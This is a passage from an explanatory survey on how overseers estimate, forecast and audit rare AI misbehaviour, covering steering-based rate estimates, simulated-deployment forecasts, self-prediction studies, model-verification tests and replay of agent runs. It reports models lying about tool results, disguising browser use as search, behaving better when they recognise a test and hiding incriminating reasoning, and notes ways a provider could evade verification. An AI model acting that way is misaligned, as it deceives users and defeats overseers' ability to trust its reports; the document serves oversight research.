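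In one test, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named certain acids. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 0.8, plain sampling found no harmful answers and could show only that the rate was probably below 4.9%. The search proved that the rate was at least 0.00006%. Some of the other lower bounds were far too small to matter in practice, but the search did find harmful answers that plain sampling missed.

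Another approach is to steer the model. Angell and colleagues add a set of numbers to a model's internal activity that makes it more likely to comply. They then sample from this altered model and correct for the change. Suppose the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful answer. Each harmful answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If 100 of 500 samples are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues' estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

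The correction works well only if the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original usually reveals a secret in an aside, but the altered model almost always announces it in the first sentence, a few hundred samples may miss the asides and make the estimate too low.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how well such methods preserve the original behaviour. Each method has to build a sampler that shows a rare behaviour in at least 10% of its answers, while keeping those answers as close as possible to the ones the original model would give when it shows the behaviour. To obtain real examples, the researchers drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. They chose 21 pairs of a prompt and a behaviour, with the behaviour's probability ranging from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. A simple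 text search could detect the behaviours, which included swearing and switching to Chinese characters.

The methods that used little compute relied on special system prompts or on steering the model. Those that used more trained the model, either on real examples of the behaviour or on answers sampled during training. No low-compute method was faithful. Prompting and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 uses of the model. Training on real examples caught up with them after about a million and kept improving, and none of the five more elaborate training methods was more efficient.

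One task was to make the model swear when asked what "get sandbagged" means, which it ordinarily does about once in 18,000 answers. Xun and colleagues scored coverage, which is poor if a sampler misses answers the original would give, and realism, which is poor if it gives answers the original would not. Zero is perfect for both, and the coverage score cannot exceed 50:

| Method | Uses of the model | Coverage | Realism |
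|---|---|---|---|
| Training on real examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Choosing among written prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The trained model gave a plausible definition with a swear word in it, while the steered one produced mostly nonsense. But 3.7 million ordinary answers would contain about 200 real examples, so training saved little of the work it was meant to avoid. The researchers also blended the altered model with the original for the first part of an answer, then let the original finish. This improved every method they tried it with.

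The low-compute methods also did poorly on four tasks with larger models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. All the methods did worse on two behaviours that only a judge model could recognise, one of which was falsely claiming to have a body. This is partly because the answers were longer, and small differences add up over more tokens.

These results do not contradict those of Angell and colleagues, who mostly steered models away from refusing, a change that researchers understand well. In *PosteriorBench*, the success of steering depended more on the type of behaviour than on how rare it was. Samplers closer to the original model also estimated its failure rate more accurately. Before relying on a steered estimate where a behaviour is rare, an evaluator can check steering against plain sampling on prompts where the behaviour is common enough to count. Outside overseers usually cannot steer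 the leading commercial models, because steering requires access to the weights.

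## Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

An overseer who can run a model many times can forecast its behaviour by simulating the situations it will meet in use and counting what it does. Sampling randomness does not prevent this in principle, because the simulated answers come from the same probabilities as the later real ones. The share of answers that contain misbehaviour therefore gets closer to the true rate as the number of answers grows. This method forecasts the distribution of behaviour, but it can't show what the model will do in any one conversation.

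### How far chance can move a forecast

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and its developer simulates 100,000 of them. The expected count is 10, but the actual count differs from one simulation to the next. For rare events, the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of the expected count, which is 3.2 here, and about 95% of simulations fall within two standard deviations. The developer will therefore usually count between 4 and 16 cases, an error of roughly plus or minus 6. For a true rate p and N simulated conversations:

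95% error in the forecast rate ≈ ±1.96 × √(p / N)

A million conversations would cut the error to plus or minus 2 in 100,000. (The formula breaks down when the expected count is close to zero, where the bounds for clean samples are more useful.)

Comparing two models takes larger samples than measuring one, because both measured rates contain chance error. If one model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 conversations on average and its successor in 15, a developer who samples 100,000 conversations from each has about an 18% chance of finding no more misbehavior in the successor.

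### Replaying real conversations

These sums assume that the simulated conversations are a fair sample of real use. Prompts that researchers write to provoke failures are not. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, therefore started from conversations that people had already had with an earlier model. Their method, developed at OpenAI, has five steps:

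1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each response, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
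5. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real responses, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

They tried this on the reasoning versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, sexual content and lying about tool results. The sample left out business customers, developers who use the API, and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat.

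The first comparison was between the simulation and the adversarial prompts that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. Those prompts come from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved, and they cover nine of the 20 categories. In 13 cases within these nine, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six wrong predictions from the adversarial prompts concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so could not show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Over all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

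Adversarial prompts are also a poor guide to the rate itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them do not represent average use. Rates measured in simulated deployment can be used directly as forecasts. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), 60 such forecasts (20 categories for each of three models) had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

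The correlation overstates how well the simulation forecasts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 in 100,000. For that model alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that their simulation would beat this simple forecast of no change, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the counts that later occurred. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

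The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

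The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Chance cannot explain the gap, because in 200,000 conversations the actual rate of 35.2 in 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, and the forecast rate of 1.7 only three or four.

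The simulation did better at detecting that calculator hacking occurred at all. The behaviour was new in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases, so this success is based on a single case.

Most of these forecasts were made after the event, including those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, then improved the method and replaced them in April, before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. After seeing the rates, the team corrected two mistakes, one of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

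### Errors from the simulated environment

A forecast can be wrong because users' requests change after a release, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model is used. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate of misbehavior came from the simulated environment or from chance. They then compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers in GPT-5.2's conversations, where only the conversations differed.

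The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software, because they had generated the simulated answers with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since removed this difference. If they are right, better engineering would fix the worst failures. However, the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled out, so fixing one could make some forecasts worse.

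Rates also drift while a model is in use. The typical week-to-week variation under one model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. A forecast based on the latest conversations may therefore be more accurate than one based on several months of them.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. One run can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and databases, and an overseer can rarely restore all of these to their earlier state. Running an untested agent on the live systems could cause the harm the overseer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent.

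The imitation was poor until the model had the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge, GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice the difference.

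OpenAI now uses such simulations before releases. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its test results will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. If an agent misbehaves in one task in 1,000 in real use but one in 100,000 when it recognises a test, running more tests that it recognises only makes the estimate of the second rate more precise. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

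Real conversations contain fewer clues that a model is being tested than conventional tests do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

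GPT-5.2's written reasoning sometimes included "metagaming", or thinking about how somebody will grade or monitor the answer. This appeared in 62% to 76% of runs on alignment tests but only 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was close to the rate in real ones.

The second measure works only if a model writes down what it is thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. A low count of metagaming in such a model could mean that it rarely thinks about tests, or that it rarely mentions them. The forecasts have the same weakness. For example, the grader for fabricated facts looks for statements that the model's written reasoning treats as untrue.

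### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations, but anyone can replay WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three of their models write a new final response to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these responses were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

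Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where the public data fall short. About two-thirds of the conversations they used contained at most two user messages, and few resembled agent work. In six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Grading without the models' reasoning, as an outsider usually would have to, raised the average error for misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

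Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. For 11 of the models, they could compare their ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll caution that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They also suspect that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious ones.

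An outsider can therefore roughly forecast how often a chatbot will misbehave, but cannot measure the forecast's error without the real rates, which only the developer has.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

Simulation needs realistic situations and many runs. Asking a model what it would do would take much less work, if the model could predict its own behaviour accurately. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on examples of it.

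The researchers asked questions such as what the second character of a model's answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply at once, without writing out the answer first. Without training for this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common result. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%).

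Training also made the models better at predicting their own randomness. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicted its own distribution perfectly, it would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. The training examples showed only the answer at temperature 0, yet the average gap between Llama's predictions and its real frequencies on the animal task fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. For GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, the gap was still 21.3 points.

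Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second character. This would explain why self-prediction failed for long answers, such as the main character's name in a story, which a model cannot work out in a single step. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user challenged it, a question closer to an overseer's concerns. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

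Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offered another explanation for the advantage. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each may predict itself better simply because nothing else in the comparison resembles it as closely. A fairer test would compare a model with a near-copy, so Song and colleagues compared 21 open-weight models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

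Researchers measured which sentence in each pair a model gave a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If models could look inside themselves, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-copy's, but they did not. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing further. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

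This weakens Binder and colleagues' evidence but doesn't refute it, because Song and colleagues asked about grammar and didn't train their models to predict themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. But those other models came from different families, so similarity could again explain the advantage. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a further doubt because, in the tests it examined, a simple statistical classifier that saw only a numerical form of the input did as well as the model itself.

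*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied more natural behaviour. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 answers when two values were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions, including on new kinds of prompt. But when the researchers trained two small models to predict both themselves and each other, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve another model's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can get the answer by running the edited prompt.

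### Asking a model how often it misbehaves

Predicting one short answer is different from predicting a rate over many situations, which is what a safety forecast needs. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied rates directly. They measured 12 models on nine tests, covering matters such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure, and asked the models to forecast the results. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model had to say how often it would give up a correct answer under pressure, subject by subject. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell in exact proportion to the measured rates:

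| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's view of AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's view of itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' views of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
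| Running the model on invented scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' measured rates | 0.53 |

The models' self-reports seemed to reflect general information about AI systems, with almost nothing specific to the model itself. Showing a model its own record on other parts of the test raised its correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same record. Larger models did not clearly do better. On four tests, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had a correlation only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, though the uncertainty was large enough that a modest improvement is possible.

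For harmful behaviours, the forecast rate was 15 percentage points lower on average when the question was about "you" than when it was about a capable AI agent in general. A model's assurance that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence, and it tends to understate the risk.

Blandfort and Pawar also tested invented scenarios by having a language model write new situations from a description of each test, then running the models on them. This was their most expensive method, but it did worse than asking about AI agents in general. The exception was a test of serious misconduct by agents, where the correlation was 0.56. Running the actual model is therefore of limited use if the situations are wrong, which fits the finding that mismatched environments caused the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

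Other models' measured rates were the best predictor overall because models tend to misbehave in the same situations. But they were useless (−0.09) on a test of whether customer service agents break company policy, where models differed most. An overseer who relies on other models' rates to predict a new model's behavior will miss whatever is specific to the new model.

Training a model on its own record improved its forecasts of the behaviour it was trained to predict, but also changed that behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the model as it was before training. The improvement did not spread to other kinds of behaviour. Binder and colleagues had more success with short answers, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a model that is about to write a word may already represent that word internally, and training can teach the model to report it. The share of conversations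 in which the model would give in to pressure does not appear in any single computation.

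## Checking and replaying one particular run

A forecast of how often an agent misbehaves does not explain a particular incident. Suppose a customer support agent has refunded $900 to the wrong person. An auditor may want to find out what the agent did, whether the model the company names wrote the agent's text, whether the run can be reproduced, and what the agent would have done in different circumstances.

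A complete, unaltered log of every message, tool call and tool result is enough to show what happened in a run, even though sampling is random, because the log contains the outcome of every draw. *NovaFabric* (2026) keeps each run in a sealed record so that tampering can be detected. A log alone is not enough to confirm which model was used, reproduce the run or explore alternatives.

### Confirming the model with a shared seed

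A provider that advertises one model can save money by serving a compressed copy of it, and an honest provider can make mistakes. Anthropic once disclosed a software bug that had gone unnoticed for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts. Karvonen and colleagues cite this bug as a reason to check providers' output. Their main method, Token-DiFR, released in November 2025, uses the Gumbel-max trick, which is how most modern serving software draws tokens.

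With this trick, the software draws a separate random number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, converts it to noise, adds the noise to the token's logit and takes the token with the highest score:

noise gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

score of token i = logit of token i + T × gᵢ

Noise of this shape makes each token win exactly as often as the softmax formula would. At temperature 0 the noise disappears, which leaves greedy decoding. For the three-token example at temperature 1, one draw might look like this:

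| Token | Logit | Random number | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| Second | 1 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Third | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The second token wins, although the first has the higher logit. The seed fixes all the noise, so anyone with the same seed and the same logits gets the same token. Token-DiFR uses this in five steps:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, the sampling settings and the seed.
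2. The provider generates a text and hands it over.
3. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the whole text, which gives the logits at every position.
4. At each position, the verifier adds the noise from the seed and subtracts the score of the provider's token from the highest score. If the two tokens match, this gap is zero.
5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

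Suppose the provider secretly uses a compressed copy, which gives logits of 2.5, 0.7 and 0. With the same noise, its scores are 2.31, 2.20 and 0.37, so it outputs the first token. The verifier's scores for the first two tokens are 1.81 and 2.50, so the gap is 0.69. An honest provider whose logits differ from the verifier's by 0.01 because of rounding can output a different token only if two scores are almost tied, and the gap is then at most 0.02. If top-p or top-k would have excluded the provider's token, the gap counts as infinite, and the verifier caps it so that a few such tokens don't dominate the average.

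Because the verifier always works from the provider's text, small differences do not compound. If each token has a 98% chance of matching, the verifier will find about 294 matches in the first 300 tokens, whereas a second copy writing its own text would have only a 0.2% chance of matching all 300. Checking also takes less time than generation, since a model often processes existing text three to five times faster than it writes new text.

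Some honest setups fall below the 98% match rate. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the rate fell to 97% when the provider used a different type of GPU and to 95% with different serving software. A provider with the wrong seed still matched 76% to 85% of tokens, depending on the model, because at most positions one token is so likely that the noise rarely changes the result. The size of the gaps is therefore more informative than the number of matches.

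Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty setup looks more suspicious than one from an honest setup. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models:

| Fault | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
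| Model weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Intermediate results stored in 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

A verifier who can accept false alarms in only 1% of cases needs closer to 1,000 tokens to detect the 4-bit weights reliably. The small change in temperature was hard to detect because the honest runs came from a mix of hardware, which widened the range of normal gaps. When the provider and verifier had the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

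A chatbot's answer is often too short for such a test, but the agent runs in *Interlock*, at roughly 17,000 tokens each, would be long enough. Even then, the result applies only to the run as a whole. In the honest setups, 0.01% to 0.24% of the provider's tokens fell outside the verifier's shortlist, which would be about 2 to 40 tokens in a run of that length. If somebody changed one decisive word from "refuse" to "approve", the average would barely move, and the changed token could easily be mistaken for numerical noise.

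Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. It needs no seed at temperature 0. Karvonen and colleagues used it this way to check five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two closely matched the advertised model. The other three diverged further, but two of those used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by using the advertised model only for requests at temperature 0.

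In a second method, Activation-DiFR, the provider also sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activity. The method detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and needs no shared sampling seed. However, it does not show that the model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send valid fingerprints.

### Confirming the model without a seed

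Most services do not share seeds, so other tests compare distributions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. They define the similarity of two answers as the number of positions at which both have the same token, then compute:

distance = average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples

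If answers from the same source agree at 10 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources agree at 7, the distance is 10 + 10 − 14 = 6. The auditor can test whether chance could produce a distance of 6 by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recomputing the distance after each shuffle.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

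A provider might notice an auditor sending the same prompt ten times and route those requests to the proper model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. They draw 100 answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy and score every answer, including the service's, by how unlikely its tokens are according to that copy. If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100, its rank is 0.73. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service's model tends to produce less likely tokens, high ranks become too common.

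In most of their experiments, this test detected substitutions more often than the one from Gao and colleagues. It was also less sensitive to trivial differences. For example, one service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and caused the older test to flag a substitution every time. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, two small open-weight models.

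*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers, so it needs neither long texts nor token probabilities. An auditor without a trusted copy of a closed model can use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the model's answers today with its answers last month. This can show that the model has changed, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

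A shared seed also limits a provider's ability to choose the answer to a single request, which a distribution test cannot do. Suppose an agent approves half of all refund requests of a certain kind, and the provider wants this one refused. The provider could generate answers until it gets a refusal and present that one as the run. Because a refusal is a normal answer, a distribution test could expose this only if the provider did it often enough to change the overall rate. With an agreed seed, only one answer is correct, apart from near-ties, as long as the provider cannot pick the seed after seeing the results.

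### Reproducing an agent's run

People use "replay" for two different procedures, as *NovaFabric* points out. One sends the recorded inputs to a live model again, which may answer differently. The other gives the agent's software the recorded answers, so that it repeats the run without calling the model at all. The second is far more dependable, but it requires a detailed record:

- the model version, instructions, tool definitions, seed and sampling settings
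- every request to the model and every answer
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- the order and time of these events, including any timeouts
- the starting state of files and databases, and the state of every random number generator

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the sampling settings the operator asked for and those the software sent, since they may differ. It also warns that stored tool results are not enough if the agent makes a different request during the replay. The replay then needs a rule for requests that have no stored result.

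In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) recorded six failures and replayed each from the record without calling a model. The results were identical in all 20 repetitions. Their system can also reuse some recorded answers while running other parts of the agent live with new code, so a developer can check whether a fix would have prevented the failure. These tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code for all six incidents, but the model's part in them was simulated.

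Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested replay with a live model on 536 failures from systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. Their tool, SymTrace, restarts the system and intercepts each request to the model or a tool. If the request matches the record, SymTrace returns the recorded result, and if it doesn't, the replay stops. Just before the step that failed, SymTrace switches to the live model and tools. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature 0:

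| | Rerun from the start | Replay up to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure in an average attempt | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.4% | 52.4% |

Every replayed step matched the record, so the remaining differences arose after the switch to live operation. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the new one because it had received too many requests. Errors by the language model that judged whether two failures were the same also lowered the figures slightly. In 71% of cases, the failure came so early that SymTrace replayed only two or three steps. In those cases, replay beat a full rerun by 10 percentage points. When SymTrace replayed at least nine steps, the advantage was 26 points.

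Random number generators outside the model can also spoil a replay. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of apps such as email, music and payments, and reran the agents' recorded code without a model. They required the same printed output, database changes and test results in two separate attempts. With the recorded seed and time limit, 42 runs met this standard. When they also reset the generator before every step, 68 did. They don't claim that the original software reset its generator this way.

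Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed the stricter comparison, the first difference was in a message about when a login would expire. Ignoring the printed output raises the number of matching runs to 66 without the resets and 70 with them. But a live agent might have reacted to the different message, and replaying fixed code cannot show whether it would have.

Matching results can also hide differences that matter later. In one run, the original agent logged in 20 times and received the same access code each time. A replay without resets passed every check but received 20 different codes, because its generator was in a different state. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest code and tried to create a playlist with the first one. The request succeeded in this replay because the first code still worked. In the replay with resets, both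 codes were the same, so logging out cancelled the access and the request failed.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a similar problem in saved copies of an environment whose tools fail at random. The copies recorded all the data but not how many random numbers the generator had already produced, so a restored copy started again from the first number instead of continuing from the original run's position. Five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 situations tested, but differed from the original in 9 situations when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Saving the generator's position removed every difference.

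An auditor should therefore compare a replay with the original run, since several replays can match each other and all differ from it. The final score was the same in all of these tests, so an auditor who compared only scores would have missed the differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program instead of a language model and did not measure whether such differences would change a model's decisions.

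*Proof of Execution* (2026) notes that even an exact replay shows only that the run is consistent with the recorded context, not that the outside world has stayed the same.

### Resampling from a chosen point

The log of a failed run shows the order of events but not which of them caused the failure. In Who&When, a benchmark for this problem, language models read the log and name the decisive step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of only about 14%. Shah proposes instead to restore the run to a chosen step, let the agent decide again, continue to the end, and repeat this many times.

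Suppose the support agent looks up an order, decides whether to refund it and carries out the decision. It decides wrongly 30% of the time, and nothing else affects the result. If the auditor restarts a bad run from either the lookup or the decision, 30% of the new runs end badly. If the auditor restarts after the decision, 100% do, because the wrong decision has already been made. The lookup gives the same rate as the decision only because restarting there also samples the decision again. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling still changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

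This rule can mislead when two mistakes cause a failure together. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, each with a 30% chance. The chance of failure is 9% before either step, 30% after one has gone wrong, and 100% after both have. A mistake therefore adds 21 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second. Shah averages over the possible orders using the Shapley value, a method from game theory, which gives each step 45.5 points of the 91-point increase. In a simulation of this case, the method's estimates for the two steps were 44 and 45 points. So far, Shah has checked the results only on artificial examples with known causes.

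Resampling can also test a proposed correction, but one successful rerun is weak evidence that the correction worked. When Luan and colleagues reran their 536 failures up to three times each without changing anything, 6.9% succeeded. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In one "repaired" run, the agent had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. It still had no weather records, but it guessed 30% from general patterns, which happened to be the accepted answer.

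*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore compares each correction with a placebo. The researchers restore a failed run to the state before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the agent continue five times. For the placebo, they do the same but keep the original action. If the agent succeeds in four of the five corrected runs and one of the five placebo runs, they credit the correction with the difference, 60 percentage points. They excluded runs whose outcome was too unstable when the agent tried again without a correction, which left 103 of 143.

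Thirteen models proposed corrections for the 62 failures among these. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Canale and Soulis note that a correction can work without identifying the original cause of the failure. An agent may be able to recover from an early mistake through a good action much later, so a successful correction shows only that the run could still be saved at the point where it was applied.

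To test whether something in an agent's history caused its behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend changing only that part of the history and continuing from the same saved state. They cite an experiment in which models openly corrected an earlier false statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as the model's own thought. This is good evidence that the apparent source affects the response, because nothing else changed. But if an earlier error also damaged a database, removing the error only from the history leaves the agent with a history that doesn't match the database.

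The same approach works on a model's reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's effect on a later one by comparing how often the later sentence appears when the earlier one is kept and when resampling replaces it with something different. If the later sentence appears in 80% of runs with the original and 30% of runs with a replacement, the earlier sentence has an importance of 0.5. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting text the model hadn't written had small and unstable effects on its decisions. The paper recommends resampling until the model itself writes a passage with the desired property.

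### Keeping the noise fixed

Resampling shows how a change affects the distribution of behaviour, but not whether the change would have altered one particular run, because every new run has new random draws. To find that out, an auditor can change one input and reuse the noise from the original run. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this by recording the Gumbel noise for each token, editing the prompt and adding the same noise to the new logits.

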